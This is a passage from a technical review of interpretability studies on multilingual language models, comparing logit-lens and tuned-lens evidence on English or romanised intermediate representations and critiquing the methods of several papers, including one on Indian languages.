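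- **Repetition:** the layout is the same, but both sides are Chinese and the model only has to copy.
- **Cloze:** the prompt describes something with its name left out, such as a gift that also grows in gardens, and the model supplies the name.

They applied the lens at the last position of each prompt and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word (花) and its English translation (*flower*) at every layer. They used the 139 single-token Chinese words and repeated the experiment with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

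In the translation and cloze tasks, neither word has any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rises sharply. The Chinese word grows slowly, overtakes it, and jumps in the last five layers. For translation into Chinese with the 70-billion-parameter model, the stages are:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Token energy | Leading language |
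|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how evenly the lens output spreads probability across tokens. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so 14 bits is close to random. An entropy of 1 bit is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

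The same order appeared at all three sizes and in every combination of task and language except Chinese repetition, where the Chinese word rose as early as the English one. Mistral-7B gave similar results for Chinese.

### Concepts that lie near English

These curves look like a model translating into English and then out again. Wendler and colleagues think that reading is too simple, mainly because of the token energy in the table. It measures how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the rows $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, where $v$ is the number of tokens:

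$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors. The denominator is the same average among the token vectors themselves, so a typical token vector would score about 100%. The hidden states stay near 20% until layer 70, even in layers where English is the most probable language. Most of their content is therefore unrelated to the next token, and the logit lens cannot detect it.

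Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space". On this view, the hidden state at layer 50 represents the idea of a flower, along with the context and the language the answer should be in. The vector for *flower* is closer to that idea than the vector for 花 because the model saw much more English in training. The last layers then turn the concept into a word in the target language and discard the rest. On this account, English is still a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

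The low token energy is good evidence that the hidden state holds more than an English word. It is weaker evidence that the rest is language-neutral, because the measure shows only that this part lies away from the token vectors, not what it contains.

The lens can also make a small lean towards English look overwhelming. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities:

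$$\frac{p_{\text{flower}}}{p_{花}} = e^{\,z_{\text{flower}} - z_{花}}$$

Here $z$ is a token's score. If *flower* scores 3 points higher than another token, it gets about 20 times that token's probability. A curve can therefore show English with nearly all the probability even if the concept is only somewhat nearer to the English word.

### Which languages the word list leaves out

Wendler and colleagues tested no Indian languages, and their rule of choosing single-token Chinese words would have left them almost no words to test in those languages. The Chinese word for "flower" is one character and one token, but the Hindi word, फूल (*phūl*), has three characters, and Llama-2's tokeniser splits Devanagari almost character by character. A single-token Hindi word would therefore have to be roughly one character long, which rules out nearly all nouns. No Odia word could qualify, because the vocabulary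 contains no Odia letters.

The other languages in the study show how one might relax the rule. Only 15 of the 115 Russian words are single tokens, so Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word:

$$P(\text{language}) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w)} P(t)$$

For *flower*, the set $\mathrm{Start}(w)$ includes *f*, *fl*, *flow* and *flower*, each with and without a space in front. For Chinese and Russian, it also includes the first byte of the word's first character. German, French and Russian words that begin with the same token as their English translation were dropped to keep the languages apart.

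This rule works less well for a language that the tokeniser splits finely. With Llama-2, the Hindi word *phūl*, "flower", would begin with the token फ, which also begins *phal*, "fruit". Any probability the lens gave to *phal* would also count as evidence for *phūl*. English has a single token for "flower", so the English score can be much more specific. In a script that the tokeniser splits into bytes, the rule would be nearly meaningless, because so many words share a first byte.

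Scoring by the first token also ignores word endings. Serbian *kuća* ("house") and *kućama* ("to the houses") begin the same way, so the method could not show at which layer a model selects the plural or the case. The latent-language results concern which word the model predicts at intermediate layers and do not cover most of morphology.

In an appendix, Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 99 words, one of which was a single token, from Estonian, a morphologically rich language with little training text. In the translation task, English appeared first and Estonian only in the final layers, though the model often failed to produce the right word. The model never succeeded at the Estonian cloze task, so the curves for that task do not show how it reaches a correct answer.

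The Estonian results do not fit well with the main paper's suggestion that a shortage of tokens for a language makes the model go through English. Wendler and colleagues proposed this after noticing that the English stage was weakest for Chinese repetition, where every word had its own token. But Estonian, with almost no single-token words, gave the results most like Chinese in the repetition task, and Estonian words overtook English ones in the middle layers. This evidence comes from only one language at one model size.

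### Content words in longer text

Prompts with only one correct answer are unusual for a language model. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models continue open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Each model wrote 720 sentences. For each word, the researchers checked whether its English equivalent was among the tokens the lens decoded from the hidden states.

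When Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat, the lens shows *water*, *lake* and *sun* before the model writes *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but it shows no English word before *du* or *le*. In the larger count, nouns and verbs often had an English stage, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. Schut and colleagues conclude that these models select content words in a space close to English and process grammatical words in the language of the prompt.

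Part of this difference may come from the test. *Lac* has an obvious English equivalent, but *du* corresponds to "of the" or to nothing at all, depending on the sentence, so a search for English counterparts will find fewer matches for words like it. The distinction between these two kinds of word is also hard to apply to a language like Turkish, where noun endings express what English expresses with separate words such as *to* and *our*. For example, the single word *evimize* means "to our house".

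The models differed a good deal in how often the English stage appeared. The table gives the results for Mandarin, along with the number of languages each model's developers list and the average token count of the Mandarin words in the study's test vocabulary:

| Model | Listed languages | Tokens per Mandarin word | Words with an English stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 3.52 | 69% |
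| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 1.47 | 41% |

These figures are further evidence against the tokeniser as the explanation. Gemma-2 and Aya split Mandarin words into almost the same number of tokens, yet the amount of English in their hidden states differs greatly. The number of training languages correctly predicts how the four models rank, and Aya is the only one whose developers list Chinese. Schut and colleagues also consider model size as an explanation, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and less English. Writing system seems to matter little, at least in Llama-3.1-70B, where the shares for Dutch, French and German (51%, 57% and 58%) are close to the 55% for Mandarin.

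Some of the apparent English may be spurious when a word is spelled the same in both languages. *Water* is both Dutch and English, for example, so its appearance in the lens output doesn't show which language the model is using. Schut and colleagues report these cases separately. Languages written in non-Latin scripts don't have this problem, so their results are easier to interpret in this one respect.

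Schut and colleagues disagree with Wendler and colleagues about what the English stage means. They found that steering vectors computed from English sentences were better at moving a model's German or French text towards a topic than vectors computed from German or French. They argue that if concepts were equally available from every language, all the vectors should work about equally well. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Wendler and colleagues also place the concepts nearer to English. To reconcile the two positions, Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes, and that a task with a single correct token may use different encodings from open-ended text.

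### Romanised spellings in the last layers

The earlier studies looked for English words, while *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) looked for Hindi and Tamil words spelled in Latin letters. When Llama-2-7B translates the French word for "door" into Hindi, the answer is दरवाज़ा, romanised as *darwaza*. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens shows pieces such as *w* and *aza* before Devanagari replaces them. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanisation.

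They measured it in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, plus Chinese and Georgian, using versions of Gemma-2, Llama-2 and Mistral with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were again translation, repetition and cloze. For each target word, the procedure was as follows:

1. Convert the word to Latin letters. For the Indian languages, they used a program that imitates how native speakers type.
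2. List the tokens that will count as a match. For the first token of the word, these are the beginnings of the romanised spelling (*d*, *da*, *dar* and so on). For tokens in the middle, any substring counts, and for the last token, any ending.
3. Have the model produce the native-script word token by token, and apply the lens to the last ten layers at each step.
4. Record a match at a layer if any listed token has a probability above 0.1.

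The score for a layer $\ell$, called the latent fraction, is the share of steps with a match, averaged over $N$ words:

$$\mathrm{LF}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{\ell,t}^{(i)}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in word $i$, and $r$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

All seven languages except Chinese showed latent romanisation. For translation from English with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the latent fraction was between 0 and 0.01 at the first token of a word in most languages, and between 0 and 0.2 at the last. The romanised spelling thus hardly appears when the model is choosing a word and is more common when it is completing one, which suggests a role in spelling more than in meaning.

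A short string can match by accident. The spelling *darwaza* has 26 different substrings, including the single letters *a*, *d*, *r*, *w* and *z*, and *a* occurs in many romanised Indian words. If the lens tends to show single Latin letters in the late layers for some unrelated reason, many of them will match one of these substrings.

As a precaution, Saji and colleagues discarded any word whose romanised tokens overlapped with those of its English translation or its native spelling. This rule excludes *rassi* ("rope"), because *rassi* and *rope* both begin with *r*. They also chose a threshold of 0.1 over 0.05 and 0.01 because it gave the best balance of true and false matches. At most nine tokens can exceed 0.1 at once, so a match has to be among the lens's top nine candidates.

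The overlap rule prevents English words from passing as romanised Hindi, but it doesn't filter out stray letters that belong to neither. Scoring each word against the romanised spelling of a different word would test this directly. If *darwaza* matched almost as often when the model was writing "flower", the matches would mean little. Saji and colleagues report no such comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though longer matches make it hard to dismiss entirely. In a chart of Llama-2-13B translating "door" into Arabic, the lens shows *Bab*, the full romanised word, a few layers before the end. For Greek *agape* ("love"), it shows *ape*. These are individual examples, and the study has no counts for Arabic or Greek.

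In the Arabic chart, the lens also shows *door*, *gate* and *gates* through most of the layers from 20 upwards, even at positions where the model has already written the first letters of the Arabic word. An English noun could not continue the output there. The lens seems to be picking up the concept the model is partway through spelling, which fits Wendler and colleagues' account better than literal translation does.

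The Chinese exception may be due more to token counts than to script. Saji and colleagues suggest that Chinese lacks latent romanisation because it is logographic and has plenty of training text. But their word list derives from Wendler and colleagues' experiment, and Gemma-2's tokeniser has single tokens for most common Chinese words. The first token of such a word is also its last, and latent romanisation is close to zero at the first token in the other languages too. Comparing only words with the same number of tokens would show whether script makes a difference.

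#### Romanised targets and the patching test

Saji and colleagues also asked the models to write their translations in Latin letters. With Gemma-2-9B, the native-script word starts to emerge at layer 40 of 42, while the romanised word emerges one or two layers earlier. They take this as a sign that romanisation is an intermediate step towards the native script.

The scoring may account for some of that lead. The score sums the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word or one of its synonyms. A vocabulary built mostly from English text has many short Latin strings and fewer pieces of Malayalam, so more tokens can count towards the romanised word. This could matter when the gap is only one or two layers.

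Their other experiment uses activation patching. They give the model one prompt to translate a word, such as "elephant", from Hindi into Italian, and another to translate a different word, such as "sun", from Malayalam into Italian. They copy the hidden states at the last token of the Hindi word, from a given layer onwards, into the matching position in the Malayalam prompt. They measure how likely the model is to write the Italian for "elephant".

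They ran this experiment with the Hindi word in Devanagari and then in Latin letters, and repeated both versions with hidden states averaged over several Indian languages. Across 200 examples, the probability of the transferred concept followed almost the same curve for both scripts, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) below 0.01. Gemma-2 therefore extracts much the same meaning from a word in either script.

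That result is useful to anyone who studies Hindi, which people often type in Latin letters. But it concerns how the model processes input words, whereas latent romanisation occurs when the model generates output. The patching test does not show whether the Latin spellings in the last layers help produce the native script or are a side effect. Finding out requires intervening on those layers.

### Models with a different mix of languages

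If the English stage comes from the training text, it should weaken or change in models trained on other mixes of languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model further trained on Chinese. They used 54 translation tasks across 13 languages and added up the lens probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in each language.

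Their charts for translation from English into Chinese differ by model. In Llama-3.1, English leads until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese leads through most of the model. In Aya, several languages appear between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which is neither the source nor the target language. English is still the strongest of them.

A token counted as Japanese may be the start of the Chinese answer, because the two languages share many characters and the word for "heart" begins with 心 in both. The dataset was designed to minimise such overlaps. English is also the input language in this example, which could raise its probability whatever the model's latent language is.

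Across all 54 tasks, Trinley and colleagues found significant differences between Aya and Llama for eight of the 13 languages. They name seven of the eight (German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian). Hindi, the only Indian language in the set, is not among those named. The output language also affected the hidden states more than the input language did, with significant changes for 12 languages compared with 7.

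Schut and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who applied the logit lens to two models and found both centred on Japanese. One, Swallow, received extra training on Japanese, and the other, LLM-jp, was trained on Japanese and English from the start. Together with the Chinese-LLaMA-2 results, this suggests that the latent language follows the dominant training language, and that English has no special status apart from its share of the data.

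However, training data alone is not enough to predict what a lens will show. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes Qwen1.5 as "not an English-centric model" because both English and Chinese have large shares of its training text. English could still lead in the middle layers, as it does in Aya. The links between languages can also be hard to predict. In the same study, after the researchers trained Mistral-7B to translate product reviews from Chinese into English, its accuracy at telling positive from negative Bengali reviews rose from 71% to 81%. When they used Swahili instead, the Bengali score fell to 54%, barely above guessing.

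#### Odia and Punjabi in BLOOMZ

Samantaray and Jyothi (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Dynamics in BLOOMZ*, provide some of the most direct evidence on Indian languages. BLOOMZ is an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, whose training text is about 70% non-English. They gave it passages and questions in Odia, Punjabi and other languages. Instead of looking for one correct word, they used a language-identification program to estimate how likely each token $t$ in the vocabulary $V$ is to belong to each language $L$, then combined those estimates with the lens probabilities at layer $j$ over a set of questions $D$:

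$$P_j(L) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D_i \in D}\sum_{t\in V} P_j(t \mid D_i)\,P(L\mid t)$$

This rule works for words of any length and needs no list of translations. It also no longer requires the token to be correct, or even sensible, for the question.

In the middle layers, probability rose for German, Estonian, Swedish, Finnish, Xhosa, Indonesian and Malay. BLOOMZ probably doesn't answer Odia questions by way of Swedish, since BLOOM's published list of training languages doesn't include Swedish, German, Estonian or Finnish. A simpler explanation is that the language-identification program has to guess from fragments a few letters long, and many Latin-letter fragments fit several European languages. The results do suggest that Latin-letter tokens appear in the middle layers, but the specific language labels are unreliable.

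The evidence from the late layers is more convincing. There, the model gives some probability to Bengali and Assamese when the target language is Odia, and to Hindi, Marathi and Nepali when it is Punjabi. The model's answers contain matching errors. Asked in Odia what Tesla was famous for, it wrote "showmanship" partly in Bengali characters. After Samantaray and Jyothi trained the model on just 103 German question-and-answer examples, the Bengali probability in the last layers fell and the model wrote the Odia answer correctly. Across the Odia test set, the score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 25.9 to 49.9 out of 100.

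The charts for Odia and Punjabi include only questions that the German training turned from wrong to right, so they probably overstate how much the related languages interfere in general. Bengali and Assamese share a script, as do Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, so the competition may be between scripts, with the program dividing the probability of each Devanagari token among the languages that use it.

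The scoring rule also affects the overall results. Samantaray and Jyothi report irregular plots with many languages mixed together for Gemma-7B and Aya-13B. Schut and colleagues, who looked only for the English equivalent of each word, found more English in Gemma-2 than in any other model they tested. These results don't contradict each other, since they involve different generations of Gemma, but the two studies can't establish whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

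### When hidden states crowd together

Holmström and colleagues address this kind of disagreement for a different group of methods by comparing 21 models. They focus on anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in a narrow range of directions. The standard way to detect it is to compute the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space should average close to 0. The average was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the models appeared to share most between languages.

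The models came from five families: BLOOM, XGLM, OPT, and the more recent Qwen3 and SmolLM3. They had between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Holmström and colleagues computed four measures of sharing and compared them with how well each model, after training on English examples of a task, did the same task in other languages:

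| Measure | What it checks | Correlation with transfer | Holds within model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | whether a token's five nearest neighbours include other languages | 0.90 | yes |
| Average neuron correlation (ANC) | whether each coordinate varies in the same way across translated sentences | 0.84 | no |
| GMM dominance | whether tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | no |
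| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | whether sentences that are close together in one language are close together in another | 0.14 | no |

The last column matters because the model families differ in many ways at once. ANC can distinguish a multilingual family from OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English, but the study found no reliable link between ANC and transfer among models of the same family.

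GMM dominance gave the wrong result for both XGLM and BLOOM-7.1B. Its values are high because of anisotropy. In BLOOM-7.1B and similar models, nearly all the variation lies along the two directions that the measure keeps, and these do not identify the language, so the clusters overlap. This undermines earlier conclusions about which languages dominate BLOOM's layers, since Shani and Basirat developed the measure on that model in 2025. Anisotropy also weakens claims of sharing that depend on CKA, because the common direction inflates CKA scores. These scores were between 0.58 and 0.73 for every model in the study, multilingual or not.

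High anisotropy may not harm the models themselves, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are among the most anisotropic models in the study and have the best transfer. They also have the highest ILO scores, at 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and 0.70 for SmolLM3, compared with 0.40 for BLOOM-7.1B. Hidden states from different languages therefore mix closely in these newer models. But ILO treats all languages alike, so it can't show whether they mix in a region near English.

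Holmström and colleagues did not test the logit lens, and their results do not overturn the studies that use it. Still, one can work out how anisotropy would affect a lens. Suppose the hidden states at some layer share an average vector $\mu$, so that each one is $h = \mu + r$, with only $r$ depending on the prompt. Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply before the unembedding matrix, the scores are

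$$Uh = U\mu + Ur$$

The term $U\mu$ raises or lowers the logits of the same tokens for every prompt. If it raises the logits of English or Latin-script tokens, the lens will be biased towards them regardless of what the model is computing.

Such a constant bias can't explain why the lens shows *flower* for one prompt and *mountain* for another. Wendler and colleagues' core finding, that the correct English word appears, therefore still holds, although $U\mu$ could exaggerate how far English is ahead of Chinese. The bias is a bigger problem for methods that accept any token of a language. A fixed preference for certain Latin fragments would by itself produce bumps like those in BLOOMZ, and BLOOM-7.1B is strongly anisotropic, with an average similarity of 0.95. The same bias might also explain the single-letter matches in *RomanLens*.

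Researchers could check this by subtracting the layer's average hidden state before applying the lens. Holmström and colleagues made the same correction to ILO, and the scores changed by an average of only 0.003. It is unclear whether logit-lens results for Odia or Hindi would be as stable, because the lens depends on the direction of the average vector as well as its size.

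## Trained lenses and the case of Indian languages

Subtracting a layer's average hidden state removes one constant error from the logit lens. The tuned lens goes further by using a trained correction at every layer to put hidden states into a form the unembedding matrix can read. These corrections depend on their training text, which is often English. Panchal and colleagues instead trained a lens mainly on Indian languages to see whether this would improve its readings of those languages.

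### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a model's final scores $z$ depend on the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add to it:

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $f_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, and norm is the rescaling that models apply before the unembedding matrix $U$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector to every hidden state, the model comes to rely on that vector, and a lens that omits it gives $U$ inputs unlike those it normally receives. They therefore replace the sum with a learned constant $b_\ell$.

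A constant can't help if the layers use different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues checked for this in Pythia 12B, an open model, by computing the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Neighbouring layers had similar matrices, and the similarity fell as the layers got further apart. The matrix often changed sharply at the last layer, which is the one $U$ expects. To undo this drift, the tuned lens also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

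$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$, called the translator for layer $\ell$, translates between the coordinates of two layers, not between languages.

To train the translators, researchers leave the model unchanged and minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its final prediction $p$ and the lens output, averaged over a large sample of text:

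$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The target is the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct. If a model wrongly predicts *Lyon* as the capital of France, training pushes the lens towards predicting *Lyon* too. This discourages the lens from learning facts the model hasn't learned.

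Belrose and colleagues started every $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. They then trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total. Their code can train a full set of translators in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and it was less biased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured certain tokens so consistently that its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. The researchers also removed single directions from the hidden states of Pythia 410M. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more (a rank correlation of 0.89), so the lens mostly relied on information the model uses.

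These tests don't compare languages. Even for BLOOM, which was trained mostly on non-English text, Belrose and colleagues trained and tested the lens on the Pile, a largely English collection, because BLOOM's validation text wasn't public.

### How an English lens can misread Hindi

A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose a model has hidden states of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens: *water*, *fire* and पानी (*pānī*, Hindi for "water"). Their rows in the unembedding matrix are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3). After the middle layer, the rest of the model just swaps the two numbers. (The example leaves out the rescaling step.)

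An English prompt that should end in *water* has the middle state (0, 1). The model swaps the two numbers to get (1, 0), which gives the three tokens *water*, *fire* and *pānī* scores of 3, −3 and 0, and *water* a probability of 95%. A prompt that should end in *fire* has the middle state (0, −1). A Hindi prompt that should end in *pānī* has the middle state (1, 0), which the model swaps to (0, 1), giving *pānī* a probability of 91%.

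Now a researcher fits a translator on the English prompts alone. It has to turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, −1) into (−1, 0), which determines the second column of $A$ and sets $b$ to zero. But the first number is zero in every English state, so the first column of $A$ has no effect on the English readings. Training gives no reason to change it, and it keeps its starting value from the identity matrix:

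$$A_{\text{English}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The English translator sends the Hindi state (1, 0) to (1, 0), which $U$ reads as *water*. Adding the Hindi prompt to the training data changes the first column and corrects the reading:

| Readout at the middle layer | English state (0, 1) | Hindi state (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
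| Logit lens | *pānī*, 91% | *water*, 95% |
| Tuned lens, English only | *water*, 95% | *water*, 95% |
| Tuned lens, both languages | *water*, 95% | *pānī*, 91% |
| Model's final prediction | *water*, 95% | *pānī*, 91% |

The English-only lens makes the Hindi computation appear to pass through an English word with high confidence. Here that is entirely a tool error, though it looks just like an English latent language. Testing the lens on more English text would not expose the problem, because the lens works perfectly on English.

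One pooled translator is enough in this example because the two languages depend on different columns of the matrix. It would not be enough if English and Hindi had similar middle states that later layers treated differently, because one matrix has to send similar inputs to similar outputs. Pooled training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in each language,

$$\sum_{g} w_g\, D_g(A,b)$$

where $D_g$ is the average KL divergence on language $g$ and $w_g$ is that language's share of the training text. If the languages conflict, the solution will favour those with the largest shares.

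### Indic-TunedLens

Panchal and colleagues trained their lens on Sarvam-1, the 28-layer model built for Indian languages, with text in eleven languages from a collection called Sangraha. They tested it on translated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| Language | Training rows (millions) | Share of rows | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 91.5 | 52% | 215 |
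| English | 17.5 | 10% | 277 |
| Hindi | 17.4 | 10% | 235 |
| Bengali | 11.5 | 7% | 216 |
| Tamil | 7.8 | 4% | 251 |
| Telugu | 7.1 | 4% | 272 |
| Malayalam | 6.4 | 4% | 265 |
| Marathi | 5.9 | 3% | 221 |
| Gujarati | 4.0 | 2% | 243 |
| Kannada | 3.6 | 2% | 261 |
| Punjabi | 1.7 | 1% | none |

Their main measure is agreement between the lens's top token and the model's, whether or not the model answers the exam question correctly.

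With the trained lens, agreement at layer 1 was 0.13 for English, 0.11 for Telugu and 0.10 for Gujarati. For the Indian languages, it was between 0.03 and 0.06 from about layer 5 to layer 20. With the logit lens, agreement stayed below 0.02 for most Indian languages until layer 15 and rose substantially only after layer 20. Panchal and colleagues conclude that the trained lens makes the model interpretable from its first layer, and that English-centred methods fail on languages with rich morphology.

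The results do support the narrower claim that, on Sarvam-1, a tuned lens matches the final prediction more often than a logit lens in early and middle layers. But the logit lens's weakness is not specific to Indian languages. Belrose and colleagues had already found a similar advantage for the tuned lens on English text. On Sarvam-1, English improved by 0.06 at layer 1, while Bengali, Nepali and Hindi, the Indian languages with the strongest early gains, improved by 0.04 to 0.06.

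#### The missing English baseline

Panchal and colleagues test an English-fitted lens on Hindi with only one question, about market concentration in monopolies. Their heatmap for this standard tuned lens has high, irregular entropy, while entropy falls more smoothly with the new lens. All their other comparisons are with the untrained logit lens, which can't show whether an English-fitted lens fails on Hindi.

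Low entropy also doesn't mean that a reading is correct. In the two-number example, the English lens has lower entropy on the Hindi state than the corrected lens, but its reading is wrong. It is also unclear how much text the standard lens was trained on, because the training description covers only the new lens.

According to the paper's equations, the new lens has one matrix and one bias per layer, shared by all eleven languages, although the paper sometimes describes these maps as "language specific". The experiment therefore can't show that each language needs its own lens. If anything, it is evidence that one lens can be useful for many languages, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that interpretability methods "cannot be language-agnostic".

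Including Punjabi only in training also does not test zero-shot transfer, although Panchal and colleagues say it lets them assess transfer to unseen languages. That would require testing the lens on a language missing from its training text.

The large share of Nepali could matter if the languages need conflicting corrections, but the row counts are only a rough guide to what the lens was trained on. Rows can differ in length. The collection also has 174 million rows, more than the 65.5 million tokens in Belrose and colleagues' entire training recipe. If Panchal and colleagues used a similar recipe, they trained their lens on only a small part of the collection, and the language mix depended on how they sampled it. Their table of settings lists a batch size of one on each of five GPUs but not the number of training steps.

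#### Low agreement and a drop at the last layer

Agreement of 0.03 to 0.06 means the lens's top token did not match the model's prediction at least 94% of the time. A lens that ignored the hidden state could still match some of the time by always choosing the model's most frequent prediction, such as a comma. A useful baseline would be a translator with $A_\ell$ set to zero, which gives the same output at every position. Without this baseline, we cannot tell how much of the middle-layer agreement comes from reading the hidden state.

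Agreement may be higher at layer 1 because a hidden state there still mostly reflects the current token, and some tokens are nearly always followed by the same one, especially inside a word. A trained translator can learn these pairs. The later drop of half or more is harder to explain. A model could discard this information in its middle layers, but Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions tend to improve with depth, so the translators may also be poorly trained.

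A clearer problem is that the logit lens's agreement, as Panchal and colleagues report it, peaks at layer 27 and then drops sharply at the final layer. At that layer, the logit lens is the model's own output, so its agreement should be exactly 1. One possible cause is that the final hidden state was rescaled twice, which would distort it, since some libraries return it already rescaled. Another is that the code compared the wrong token positions. Panchal and colleagues don't explain the drop, and until someone does, the other agreement figures are uncertain too, because an error in the final layer's predictions could affect the target that every layer is compared with.

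The figures for gains and agreement also seem inconsistent. Telugu's agreement was 0.11 at layer 1. If its logit-lens score was below 0.02, as it was for most Indian languages, then it gained more than 0.09. Yet the paper lists the strongest early gains as 0.04 to 0.06, for Bengali, Nepali and Hindi. Telugu's logit-lens score may have been 0.02 or higher, or the two charts may number the layers differently.

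A second measure, the average rank of the correct token, has similar problems. For most languages it is between 4 and 5 with the logit lens and between 3.9 and 4.7 with the new lens. Sarvam-1's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so an average rank of 4 would mean that the lens nearly always ranks the correct token near the top. That is hard to believe when the lens ranks it first less than 2% of the time. The average may cover only cases in which the correct token made a short list of candidates, which would leave out the worst failures.

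#### Does the lens locate morphology?

Panchal and colleagues take the gains in layers 1 to 4 as a sign that Sarvam-1 analyses word forms there and handles meaning and sentence structure later. They add that this happens earlier in agglutinative languages such as Tamil and Telugu.

Their data don't test this. A gain at layer 3 means the tuned lens beats the logit lens there, which depends on how badly the logit lens does at that layer as well as on what the model computes. The experiment also doesn't separate word stems from endings, or compare words with many parts to words with few. A direct test could take sentences that differ only in a case ending or tense and find the layer at which the lens first gives the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

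The pattern across languages doesn't fit the explanation well, because the languages with the largest early gains include English and Hindi, whose word forms are simpler than those of Tamil or Telugu. The amount of training text is a competing explanation. The three Indian languages with the strongest early gains, Nepali, Hindi and Bengali, also have the most training rows, and more text should improve the lens for a language whatever its grammar. But row counts can't explain everything, since Gujarati also has high agreement at layer 1.

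The paper also reports that accuracy spikes at the positions of the answers. The highest spike, 0.95, is at position 380 in Marathi. But questions differ in length, so the answer can't be at the same position in all of them, and perhaps only a few long questions reach position 380. Aligning the questions at the answer, instead of at the start, would show whether the lens is more accurate at answers.

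### Whether training hides an English stage

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training might hide an English stage, and Saji and colleagues avoided it because it might hide romanised spellings.

Their worry is justified, because an affine map can do some of the translation itself. Suppose the hidden state at layer 20 holds the concept of water and, separately, the fact that the answer should be in Hindi. The model combines these into *pānī* only at layer 30, but an affine map can combine them at layer 20. It gives 2 points to both *water* and *pānī* because of the concept, then adds 2 points to every Hindi token and subtracts 2 from every English one because of the language. *Pānī* ends up with 4 points and *water* with 0, so *pānī* gets about 98% of the probability they share. The lens therefore shows the Hindi word ten layers before the model produces it.

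Layer 20 contains enough information to work out the Hindi word, but the model has not yet chosen that word. This is therefore a tool error only if the tool's output is taken to show the model's choice.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested how much the choice of lens matters. They fitted tuned lenses on equal numbers of examples from 27 languages, including Hindi, Marathi, Arabic and Serbian. They then gave several models exam questions in ten non-English languages, took hidden states from the middle of each prompt and used each lens to generate short continuations from those states. A language-identification program labelled the language of each continuation.

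In the later layers, the logit lens gave much more probability to English, while the tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens may partly replace evidence about the middle layers with the language of the final output, as Wendler and colleagues feared. But the same shift would also appear if the logit lens exaggerated English and the tuned lens corrected this.

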